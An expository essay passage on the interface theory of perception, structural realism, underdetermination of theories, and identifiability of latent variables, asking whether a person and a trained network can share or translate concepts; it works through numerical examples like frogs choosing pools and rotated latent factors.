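Suppose that levels 3 and 4 look green to her and all the others look red. Green pools are worth 10 and red pools are worth 2 on average. The chance that at least one of the two pools looks green is 1 − (4/6)² = 5/9, so her expected payoff is

5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 2 = 6.44

Her percepts track the payoff, but they don't preserve the order of salinity, because the freshest and saltiest pools look the same. A second frog's percepts do preserve the order, because she sees levels 1 and 2 as one colour and levels 3 to 6 as the other. Pools in the saltier group are worth 6 on average and the others 2, so she can expect 8/9 × 6 + 1/9 × 2 = 5.56. No other order-preserving division does better. Dividing the levels down the middle wouldn't help her, because both halves have the same average payoff.

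Martínez calculated a larger version in which the animal has four percepts and chooses among three items, and the quantity varies continuously from 0 to 1. When the payoff peaked in the middle of the range, the best percepts that preserved the order yielded 0.48, while the best percepts overall yielded 0.67. When the payoff rose with the quantity, the best percepts overall preserved the order.

The second frog does worse because it has too few percepts. A frog that could tell all six levels apart would expect 6.89, more than either of the others. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint by independent researchers, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) checked every possible case in a world with four states and found that adding distinctions to a representation never lowers the best payoff it allows, provided there is no penalty for making them. But a representation that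 carries more information than another can still do worse if it leaves out what the task requires. Suppose the states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the left digit. A representation that only separates the first two states from the last two always gives the right answer. One that merges 00 with 10 and separates everything else carries 50% more information but is right only 75% of the time.

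### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

The two frogs have different percepts. The best-known mathematical argument for the interface theory instead compares two animals that have the same percepts and use them differently. It comes from Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. Their model has four parts:

- a set W of world states, with a prior probability for each state
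- a set X of percepts
- a perceptual map p from W to X, which may be noisy, so that one state can produce different percepts on different occasions
- a payoff function f that gives each world state a fitness value of zero or more

Each animal knows the prior, the map and the payoff function. It sees several options through its percepts and picks one. An animal with the Truth strategy works out which world state is most likely to have caused each percept. It then compares the payoffs of those states and takes the option with the highest. An animal with the Fitness-only strategy calculates the expected payoff of each percept x,

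F(x) = Σ f(w) · P(w | x)

where the sum covers all the world states, and picks the option for which F(x) is highest.

Prakash and colleagues illustrate this with three foods and two percepts, x₁ and x₂:

| Food | Prior probability | Chance of producing x₁ | Chance of producing x₂ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| w₂ | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| w₃ | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

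By Bayes' rule, an item that produces x₁ is w₁ with probability 1/13, w₂ with probability 9/13 and w₃ with probability 3/13. For x₂ the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth animal therefore takes x₁ to be w₂, worth 4, and x₂ to be w₃, worth 3, and chooses x₁. But the expected payoff is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5 for x₁ and 4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 for x₂. The Fitness-only animal chooses x₂ because it accounts for the one-in-five chance of getting w₁, the very nutritious food.

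Now suppose two animals meet one item of each kind and take one each. If they use the same strategy, one gets 6.6 and the other gets 5, for an average of 5.8. If they use different strategies, each gets its favourite, so the Fitness-only animal gets 6.6 and the Truth animal gets 5. Fitness-only therefore does better than Truth against either opponent, averaging 5.8 rather than 5 against a Fitness-only animal and 6.6 rather than 5.8 against a Truth animal. In a very large population, it will drive Truth to extinction.

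The theorem generalises this. Across all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of percepts. The bound is 1/3 for four percepts, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. It says nothing about the simplest creatures. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, a 2025 paper that builds on the theorem, mentions the single-celled *Euglena*, which has a light detector with two states. With two percepts the formula gives −1.

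The central inequality in the proof is true almost by definition. Fitness-only picks the percept with the highest expected payoff, so no other choice can have a higher one. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular for a similar reason, because evolution favours whatever improves fitness. The theorem adds an estimate of how often the two strategies will choose differently, since Truth can match Fitness-only's expected payoff only when both choose the same percept.

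That estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Prakash and colleagues divide the |X| ways the favourites could coincide by the number of pairs of different percepts, |X|(|X| − 1)/2. This is odd, because those pairs don't include the coincidences. If each favourite were drawn separately at random, the two would coincide with probability 1/|X|, and the stated bound would still hold.

However, the two strategies' favourites aren't independent, because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. If each percept covers a narrow range of salinity, and payoffs change gradually with salinity, the most likely level within a range will be worth about as much as the average level, so the two strategies will usually agree. The estimate works best if payoffs vary erratically from one state to the next, and the proof allows payoff functions that are discontinuous everywhere. But as Berke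 and colleagues point out, if similar amounts of something had unrelated payoffs, there would be no point in perceiving how much of it there was. The bound describes a typical function in the space of all payoff functions, which may be very unlike the payoff function in a typical environment.

The Truth strategy is also an odd model of accurate perception. An animal using it assumes the most likely state of the world and ignores its uncertainty, like someone who buys no fire insurance because the house probably won't burn down. The Fitness-only animal uses the probability of every world state given the percept, so it needs more knowledge of the world than the Truth animal uses. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) similarly concludes that "fitness needs truth", based on a different model in which the fittest possible way of choosing actions resembles Bayes' theorem.

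Prakash and colleagues chose the Truth strategy because it is the strategy most likely to identify the true state. They put both strategies in the same Bayesian framework so that the two could compete, but they think perception really involves inference among the animal's own representations rather than about states of the objective world. They think these representations may share no structure with the world. The theorem doesn't establish this further claim, since the winning animal in their model has a correct account of how world states produce percepts.

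### Animals with more than one goal

So far the frog has only had to lay eggs. In Berke and colleagues' example she also eats fly larvae, which are best in fresh water. Suppose that the payoffs for feeding at levels 1 to 6 are 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. She knows whether she is hungry or ready to lay, but her goal doesn't change how the pools look to her. The expected payoffs are now:

| What the frog can distinguish | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
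|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 3–4 from the rest | 6.44 | 5.00 | 5.72 |
| Levels 1–2 from the rest | 5.56 | 6.33 | 5.94 |
| All six levels | 6.89 | 6.94 | 6.92 |

The frog whose percepts are tuned to egg-laying can do no better than chance when she is hungry, because the pools she sees as green and those she sees as red are equally good for feeding. If both goals matter equally, the frog whose percepts preserve the order now does better. No other way of dividing the six levels between two percepts does better than hers.

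Martínez found the same reversal in a model based on bark beetles, some of which use both the smell of a tree and the colour of its bark to decide whether to settle there. In the model, the best concentration of an odour is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones. The beetle's sense of smell has four percepts and no information about colour. Percepts tuned to both peaks give a payoff of 0.44. Percepts that preserve the order of concentrations give 0.66, because the beetle can combine them with what it sees, preferring the weakest odour on a dark tree and the strongest on a light one. Preserving the order stops being the better strategy only when the distance between the two peaks is less than about one standard deviation of the payoff curves. Martínez found these values with a numerical search, which he notes could have missed a better solution.

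In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered animals with several goals. They saw no principled reason why more goals should make perception more veridical, but they left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues built one using the same kind of evolutionary simulation as Hoffman's group. It had 11 quantities of a resource and two percepts, red and green. A perceptual system counted as veridical if it preserved the order of the quantities, with all the reds on one side of the greens. Only about 1% of the possible systems do this. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents with random perceptual systems. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, and those that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations. No payoff function only rose or only fell as the quantity increased, because veridical perception would then have won trivially.

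After 1,500 generations with a single payoff function, a veridical system was the most common in only 8% of simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. The figure rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. An animal doesn't need thousands of goals for veridical perception to win, because the random payoff functions were often similar. With just two goals, veridical systems won in 91% of simulations when the payoff curves overlapped by about half, and in all simulations when they overlapped by about 10%.

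These results assume that an animal's goals don't change what it perceives. If a frog saw pools differently when she was hungry, she could have one interface for feeding and another for laying eggs. Berke and colleagues give some evidence that human perception is inflexible in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. But they acknowledge that this inflexibility is still controversial, and present their argument as conditional on it. They also expect specialised interfaces to survive in animals that can perceive more dimensions than they have goals.

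The simulations also use a weak standard of truth. An agent that sees quantities 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green counts as veridical, although it can't tell 6 from 11. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint published in March 2026, replaces this standard with a graded one. He asks how well an animal can estimate payoffs from its percepts, on average across all its tasks. For any two world states, he defines

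σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

which measures how much the difference between them matters. He then shows that an animal's total error is a weighted sum of σ² over all the pairs of states that it sees as the same. If no task distinguishes two states, merging them costs nothing. If any task that the animal actually faces does distinguish them, merging them always adds to the error.

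For the frog, levels 1 and 6 are equally bad for eggs but differ by 10 for feeding, so σ² is (0 + 100)/2 = 50. For levels 3 and 4, σ² is only (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so if she has to merge two levels, she should merge these.

Dalla Riva's result, which he calls ecological veridicality, is that selection preserves the distinctions an animal's tasks require, as far as its number of percepts allows. The single-goal interface is a special case. Like Berke and colleagues, he assumes percepts stay the same across tasks. His result also makes accuracy relative to an animal's way of life. A creature with few tasks could ignore most of the world without doing worse, and one with many could still miss distinctions that never affected it.

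### Replies, and the charge of self-defeat

Hoffman and his colleagues have answered several critics. The psychologist Barton Anderson argued in 2015 that animals need to know which way to adjust. An animal that perceives only the payoff can tell that its salt level is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less. Hoffman and his colleagues replied that the animal can try an action and see whether things improve, as reinforcement learning programs do. They added that fitness often depends on too many quantities to track. An animal can learn to eat eggs and avoid poison ivy without perceiving any vitamins. Perceiving the quantity therefore isn't strictly necessary, but trying things out takes time and can be dangerous, and an animal that perceives the quantity can skip some of the trials.

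In *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, Cohen (2015) objected that the theory misunderstands what it is for a perception to represent something. Nobody can call a perception false without first saying what it represents. If the jewel beetle's perception means "shiny brown surface", the beetle perceives the bottle correctly and only makes a mistake in what it does next. Hoffman and his colleagues answered that evolutionary games, like formal logic, give results that don't depend on what the symbols mean. That is true of the mathematics, but to use the beetle as an example of false perception, they still have to say what its perception represents.

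The most serious objection is that the theory undermines its own evidence. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, animals and experiments. If perception hides the structure of the world, these observations are icons too, and it's unclear why anyone should trust a theory based on them. A commentary published by the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, argues that the theory ends in solipsism and contradicts itself. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a 2023 paper by Hoffman and colleagues, recognises the difficulty. It asks how evolution, which describes organisms foraging in space and changing over time, can be consistent with the claim that space and time aren't fundamental.

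They answer that the theorem needs only the abstract form of evolution, in which things vary, compete and copy themselves. It makes no assumption about what the world states are, so it doesn't require real organisms in real space. The published version of the theorem, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), is also conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. Read this way, the argument derives a conclusion its opponents reject from premises they accept, so someone can make it without believing those premises.

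This defence protects the theorem but not its application to people. To conclude that human perception isn't veridical, one also has to know from observation that humans evolved, how their payoffs depended on the world, and how many different goals they had. Even if the premises imply that conclusion, opponents can reject one of them. Berke's simulations suggest that it should be the assumption of a single goal.

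Hoffman's side also replies that the quantities physicists measure, such as salinity or length, are part of the human interface, so when a percept matches a measurement, one part of the interface matches another. This reply would apply to the simulations as well. But it weakens the evidence for the theory as much as the evidence against it, because the jewel beetle seems deluded only when we compare what it does with our own observation that the object is a bottle.

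They also say that quantum experiments confirm the theory's prediction that no physical object has a definite position or spin when nobody observes it. Those experiments rule out a large class of theories in which particles have definite properties and influence one another no faster than light, but they don't rule out every theory with definite properties. Bohmian mechanics, for example, gives particles definite positions at all times and makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory by allowing faster-than-light influences.

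### Structure without resemblance

Both sides in this debate accept that an accurate percept doesn't have to resemble its cause. Cohen objected that the interface theory's definition of veridical perception required a perception to be identical to the thing perceived. Hoffman's side replied that a perception only had to preserve structure, meaning that the map from the world to percepts should be a homomorphism. If a stands in a certain relation to b in the world, the percept of a should stand in a matching relation to the percept of b. Similarly, a longer column of mercury in a thermometer means a hotter room, although length doesn't resemble heat.

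Structural realism makes the same idea into a general account of scientific knowledge. John Worrall defended it in a 1989 paper, *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?*, as a way to reconcile two facts. Scientific theories are so successful that they must be getting something right, yet many successful theories of the past described things that don't exist. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light from the early nineteenth century. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic substance called the ether. He worked out how much light a surface reflects when a ray arrives at angle i and continues inside at angle r. For one direction of polarisation, the size of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one is

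sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

For light that strikes water at 45°, r is about 32° and the ratio is about 0.23, so the water reflects around 5% of the energy. Physicists later gave up the ether, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which treats light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields, gives exactly the same equation. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

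Structural realism lies between Locke's position and Kant's. It holds that we may never know what things are like in themselves, but we can know how they relate to one another. James Ladyman asked in 1998 whether it is a claim only about what we can know or also about what exists. He favoured the stronger version, in which structure is fundamental and things may have no hidden natures. The weaker version, which is only about what we can know, is enough for a theory of perception.

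In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to the idea that we know only the world's structure. He pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any structure. For example, six pebbles can have the same order as six levels of salinity if we choose the order ourselves. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that a percept shares some structure with the world until we specify which relations count. For the frog, an obvious candidate is the order in which the salinity levels appear as a pool dries out, because that order exists whether or not she perceives it.

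Hoffman's side denies that evolution would make perception preserve even the world's structure. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, ask whether the structures we perceive exist independently of us. As Dalla Riva summarises their proofs, the chance that a single payoff function preserves a structure such as an order approaches zero as the number of world states grows. For example, six levels of salinity with six different payoffs can be ranked by payoff in 720 ways, and the payoff rises or falls steadily with salinity in only two of them. With ten levels, the chance is about one in 1.8 million.

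But this result again concerns a single payoff function, chosen as though all rankings were equally likely. When the same percepts must serve many goals, Dalla Riva's theorem implies that selection restores the distinctions needed for those goals. So the case for structural realism about perception is strongest for creatures that use the same percepts for many purposes, as humans probably do.

Two such minds could understand each other without perceiving things as they are. Suppose one mind perceives the six levels of salinity as six musical notes and the other as six shades of grey, neither of which resembles salt. If both preserve the order, the lowest note corresponds to the palest grey, the next note to the next grey, and so on. If p_A maps levels to notes and p_B maps levels to greys, then p_B ∘ p_A⁻¹ translates notes into greys by going from a note back to the level that caused it,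 then forward to the shade. Once the two minds have matched their percepts on enough shared pools, they can translate without knowing what salinity is in itself.

This works because each mind distinguishes all six levels. If they have fewer percepts, preserving the order isn't enough. The frog that separates levels 1 and 2 from the rest expects 5.56 from laying eggs and 6.33 from feeding, and so does a second frog that separates levels 5 and 6 from the rest. Both frogs preserve the order, have the same goals and do equally well, but neither can translate all of the other's percepts. Whatever looks fresh to the first frog falls in the second frog's fresher group, but the first frog's other percept covers levels 3 to 6, which the second frog splits between its two percepts.

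Agreement between minds can also come from shared needs. Two frogs that need pools only for laying eggs, and see levels 3 and 4 as green and everything else as red, would agree about every pool. But neither could tell the freshest pool from the saltiest, so their agreement wouldn't help an animal looking for fresh water.

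## If two models make the same predictions, must they share latent variables?

No, two models can agree on every possible observation and still describe different hidden causes, as the doctor and the machine did on a small scale with the chest X-rays. Philosophers have general arguments for this, and statisticians have worked out which extra assumptions would solve their own version of the problem.

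### Quine and Putnam

In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), Quine considered whether every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it but predicts the same observations. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, recounts how Quine easily made one such rival by swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new theory contradicts the old one, but only the names have changed. Quine's thesis therefore holds that our theory of the world is bound to have a rival that no redefinition of terms, "however devious", could turn into the original. He considered it an open question whether this thesis is true.

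Johannesson proves the thesis for a large class of theories, those that are consistent, have axioms that a computer could check, and postulate infinitely many theoretical entities. General relativity should qualify, because a formal version of it would need infinitely many real numbers. To build the rival theory, he renames a theoretical term throughout the original and adds that the old term applies to nothing. This version is still easy to translate into the original. He then adds the axioms of arithmetic and a sentence about numbers that encodes the claim that the theory so far is consistent. A relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the original theory can't interpret the new one, although both make the same predictions.

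So matching predictions don't guarantee a translation. But the rival model is contrived, and the proof doesn't show how often models that learn from data will lack one.

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, published around 1980, applies even to a single theory. Suppose a theory of an outbreak contains two true sentences, "Ann has a fever" and "Ann infected Bo", and there is a third patient called Cal. We can reinterpret the names so that "Ann" refers to Bo, "Bo" to Cal and "Cal" to Ann. If we shift the other terms in the same way, "has a fever" applies to Bo because Ann has one, and "infected" relates Bo to Cal because Ann infected Bo. Every sentence that was true before, including these two, is still true, so the truth of the theory doesn't determine what its words refer to. Pointing at the patients would help settle what the names refer to, but we could instead swap only things that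 nobody can point at and leave everything observable in place.

An obvious reply is that "Ann" refers to Ann because she is causally connected to the people who use her name. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that "causal" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis objected in 1984 that whatever fixes reference doesn't have to be another sentence. If some properties are more natural than others, words may refer to the natural ones where possible, and "is next in the circle after someone with a fever" is a poor candidate. Statisticians similarly rule out rival latent variables by restricting which ones are eligible.

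### Rotated latents

Suppose a doctor explains two readings with two latents, the severity of a patient's infection, z₁, and of their dehydration, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The readings, measured as differences from their averages, are

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

The machine uses different factors:

w₁ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

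w₂ = −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

If we plot every patient's infection against their dehydration, w₁ and w₂ describe the same points using axes turned by about 37°. In the machine's terms, the readings are

x₁ = 2.2w₁ − 0.4w₂

x₂ = 2w₁ + w₂

The machine's factors also have variance 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which for normal variables like these means they are independent. Both models give each reading a variance of 5 and the pair a covariance of 4. Those numbers determine a normal distribution with mean 0, so we could not tell the models apart from any amount of data on the two readings.

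The same holds for a rotation by any angle. Suppose the readings are x = Az, where z is a list of independent standard normal latents and A is a table of weights. The readings then have covariance AAᵀ. Rotating the latents with a matrix R changes the weights to ARᵀ. The covariance is then ARᵀRAᵀ, which equals AAᵀ because RᵀR is the identity.

The difference matters when someone acts. If the doctor tells the machine to reduce "infection" by 1 and it reduces w₁ by 1 instead, infection falls by only 0.8 and dehydration falls by 0.6. Reversing the rotation would give an exact translation, but the angle can't be determined from the readings.

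### Why the shape of the distribution matters

Rotation causes no visible change here because two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud of points, which looks the same from every angle. Independent variables with other distributions lack this symmetry. Suppose infection and dehydration can each be only +1 or −1, with equal probability. The four combinations form the corners of a square. Patients with +1 for both have w₁ = 1.4 and w₂ = 0.2, and only these patients have w₁ = 1.4. Knowing that w₁ is 1.4 is therefore enough to determine w₂, so the machine's factors are no longer independent, even though their covariance is still 0. If the machine has to use independent factors, the only rotations left are 90°, 180° and 270°, which just reorder the latents or change their signs.

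This is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering hidden sources from their mixtures. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory. When the mixing is linear, as in the doctor's equations, the sources are identifiable, except for their order, signs and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

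The ambiguity returns if the mixing can be nonlinear. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are then infinitely many solutions. In one solution, the first latent is the first reading itself, and the second is the percentile rank of each patient's second reading among patients with the same first reading. A patient is as likely to be at the 10th percentile as at the 90th, whatever their first reading, so the two latents are independent. Together they also determine both readings. They therefore qualify as two independent hidden causes, although the first is observed directly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any observable could count as an independent component.

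A representation is disentangled if changing a single underlying factor, such as an object's position, changes a single variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of two or more independent continuous latents, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new latent depends on all the old ones. Each alternative can produce exactly the same data as the original set. A method given only the data can't tell which of the two sets is real, so its representation must be entangled with at least one of them.

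Their theorem covers distributions that a simple rotation would visibly change. Suppose two independent latents are spread evenly from 0 to 1. We can convert them to normal variables, rotate those, and convert back. With the 37° rotation, a patient whose latents were 0.84 and 0.50 now has values of about 0.79 and 0.27. The new latents are still evenly spread and independent of each other.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data wouldn't help. But the theorem is about arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that leads a learner to the right latents. Locatello and colleagues looked for such structure by training over 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good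 models without labels for the true factors. The networks were small and the images mostly simple, so the experiments don't rule out helpful structure in larger systems.

### What makes latents identifiable

Additional information can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the doctor's normally distributed patients are in ward A, while in ward B infection has a higher variance of 4. The latents are still independent in ward B and affect the readings in the same way, but the covariance of the machine's factors there is −0.48 × 4 + 0.48 × 1 = −1.44, so the factors are not independent. If the machine's data include each patient's ward and its factors must be independent in both wards, w₁ and w₂ are ruled out, and only the doctor's latents remain, up to order, sign and scale.

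The ward is an auxiliary variable, meaning an observed variable that changes how the latents are distributed. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that auxiliary variables or time-series data can make even nonlinear models identifiable. With an auxiliary variable, we have to assume that the latents are independent once we know its value, and that this variable changes their distributions in enough different ways. The mixing also has to be invertible, which means that the observables determine the latents.

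Another option is to assume that each latent affects only some of the observables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses such a pattern to rule out rotations, but its full result for nonlinear mixing also requires the mixing to be invertible.

Interventions give more direct evidence. If a drug cures every infection, setting z₁ to 0, the doctor's equations become x₁ = z₂ and x₂ = 2z₂, so the readings fall on a line with a slope of 2. In the machine's model, setting w₁ to 0 would produce a line with a slope of −2.5, and setting w₂ to 0 would produce one with a slope of about 0.9. The machine's model can therefore represent the drug only as acting on both of its factors at once. This is evidence against the machine's factors only if we assume that the drug acts on a single latent and leaves the mixing unchanged.

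Comparing different classes of observations can also help identify hidden concepts. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that these concepts are identifiable if the classes are diverse enough, without assuming particular types of concept or equations connecting concepts to data. When the classes aren't diverse enough to identify every concept, comparing some of the classes can still identify as many concepts as possible. The learner has to know each observation's class, so someone or something must already have sorted the observations.

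### From true causes to chosen concepts

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover the real causal variables behind data such as images. Their guarantees usually require about as many different environments as there are latents, so a thousand latents might require a thousand datasets. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts that people care about, and they don't require the latents to be the true causes of anything.

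They treat a simple concept as a direction a in the space of latents. An image has a redness of b, for example, if ⟨a, z⟩ = b, which means that a certain weighted sum of its latents equals b. To teach this concept, someone starts with a general collection of images and selects those with a redness of about b. If p(z) is the original distribution of latents, the distribution in the selected set is proportional to

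p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩)

where q is a bell curve that allows for mistakes in judging redness.

They prove that n + 2 datasets are typically enough to identify n concepts, so seven datasets are usually enough for five concepts, even if there are a thousand latents. The datasets must be varied enough. In particular, for any two concepts, at least one dataset must select for the first without selecting for the second. If every set of red objects were also a set of small objects, the learner couldn't separate redness from smallness. The method recovers how red each image is relative to the others, but not the zero point or the scale. It doesn't determine anything about the latents beyond the chosen concepts.

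In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the researchers recovered the concepts with R² between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. They also adapted an existing method for making a language model more truthful by adjusting its internal activations. Their version raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier version. However, they assumed that the model represented truth as a direction, so this result doesn't test the theorem.

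Looking for human concepts instead of true causes makes the problem more relevant to communication between people and machines. A doctor doesn't need the machine to have found the true causes of disease if it can reliably locate what she means by "infection". But the theorem assumes that a suitable direction exists. If her concept depends on the machine's factors in a complicated way, no weighted sum of them will match it.

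### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Another argument is that if every sufficiently capable agent needs an accurate model of the world, a capable machine and a capable person might have to share one. But the term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, so it matters exactly what each theorem proves.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes good decisions after its environment changes. The agent is told what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects.

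"Robust agents learn causal world models" shows that anyone who can see a robust agent's decisions under enough different changes to its environment can work out the environment's causal structure. The method is to find the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose an agent should treat a patient if the chance of infection is above 50%. We tell it that an accident has infected a fraction q of the patients, and that the rest are as before. If the usual chance of infection is p, the chance is now q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts treating when q passes 37.5%, we can infer that p is 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.50.

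For almost all environments that meet Richens and Everitt's conditions, an agent that always chooses optimally reveals the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its success. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem requires the agent to make good decisions under changes to every variable in the environment. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to others.

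Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that do affect their environment and pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. A goal can have up to n steps. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, then an estimate P̂ worked out from the agent's choices satisfies

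|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. For example, it can try to make a stiff door open at most k times in a hundred attempts, or more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The value of k at which it switches reveals roughly how often the door opens.

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a 20% probability can be wrong by at most six percentage points. For a probability of 0.1%, the maximum error is about half a point, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know very little about rare events. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

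They also tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Neither theorem determines which variables an agent uses internally, because the researchers choose the variables in both. Richens and Everitt tell the agent about each change in terms of their variables, and Richens and colleagues write each goal in terms of their states. The agent's choices then reveal probabilities for those variables. A machine that reasons with w₁ and w₂ could convert questions about infection and dehydration into its own terms and make the same choices as the doctor. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove an agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also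 say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it couldn't see the whole state of its environment.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends their result to partially observable environments and to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the best policy chooses its first action by computing which of two outcomes is more likely, then moves at random, and may achieve its goal without detecting that it has.

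This works because the goals refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The machine that a doctor rewards for thermometer readings has a goal of this kind. It needs to know what makes the thermometer show 37°C, but the theorem doesn't require it to know about infection.

### A person and a trained network

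Identifiability results are more useful here because they concern which latent variables a model has. They apply to a person and a network only if both models satisfy the assumptions and fit the same data exactly, and neither model is likely to do so.

Some of the assumptions are reasonable approximations. People and networks both get data that vary over time and across many contexts, so auxiliary variables are plentiful. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the training data of powerful language models are diverse enough to essentially meet their conditions, though they don't test this. People also intervene in the world all the time, and a network can learn from records of those interventions. But a change that affects one variable in a person's model may affect many in the network's.

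The independence assumption is harder to defend, because old age, heart disease and loneliness tend to occur together, and sorting patients by ward or year won't make them independent. Rajendran and colleagues avoid this assumption by not restricting how the latents are originally distributed.

They still assume that the observables determine the latents, as do the nonlinear results based on auxiliary variables. But the observables don't determine many things people care about, such as whether a hidden genocide is under way in Wentworth's example, so the guarantee covers only what can be inferred from the available instruments.

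The most practical way to match a person's concepts is probably to have people label examples, as in the datasets for redness. Rajendran and colleagues allow for labelling mistakes but assume they are random and equally likely in either direction. When the evidence is misleading, as with a stuck thermometer, people will make the same mistake every time, and the network may learn "looks healthy to a doctor" instead of "healthy".

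## When is a translation between two models guaranteed to exist?

Most of the identifiability results try to recover every latent in a model, so they need strong assumptions about how the latents produce the data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider a single latent instead. Suppose Alice's model has a latent for some concept, and she knows very little about how Bob's model works. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if her latent meets two conditions, Bob's latents must contain enough information to work it out, and that no weaker conditions would guarantee this.

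### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how likely every combination of readings is, but they can disagree about everything else. In a toy example from *Elementary Condensation*, a 2026 blog post, a fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each word in a short text is then chosen at random from two words on that topic: cat and dog for animals, or hammer and saw for tools. X₁ is the first word and X₂ is the second.

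The first condition is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The topic accounts for all of the correlation between the two words. If we don't know the topic, seeing "cat" first raises the chance that the second word is "dog" from 25% to 50%. If we know that the topic is animals, the chance is 50% whatever the first word was.

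Redundancy, the second condition, requires each observable to be enough on its own to work out the latent. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ for which

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The topic meets this condition too, because we can infer it from any one of the four words. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is a photograph of a bike, in which we can work out the bike's colour from any one of many small patches.

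A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions. A latent can meet one condition without the other. For example, the first word, treated as a latent, mediates between the two words, because once we know it, we can't learn anything more about it from the second word. But it isn't redundant, because we can infer the first word's topic from the second word but not the first word itself.

Few real concepts will meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, or uncertainty. The redundancy error for X₁ is H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone learns X₁. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.

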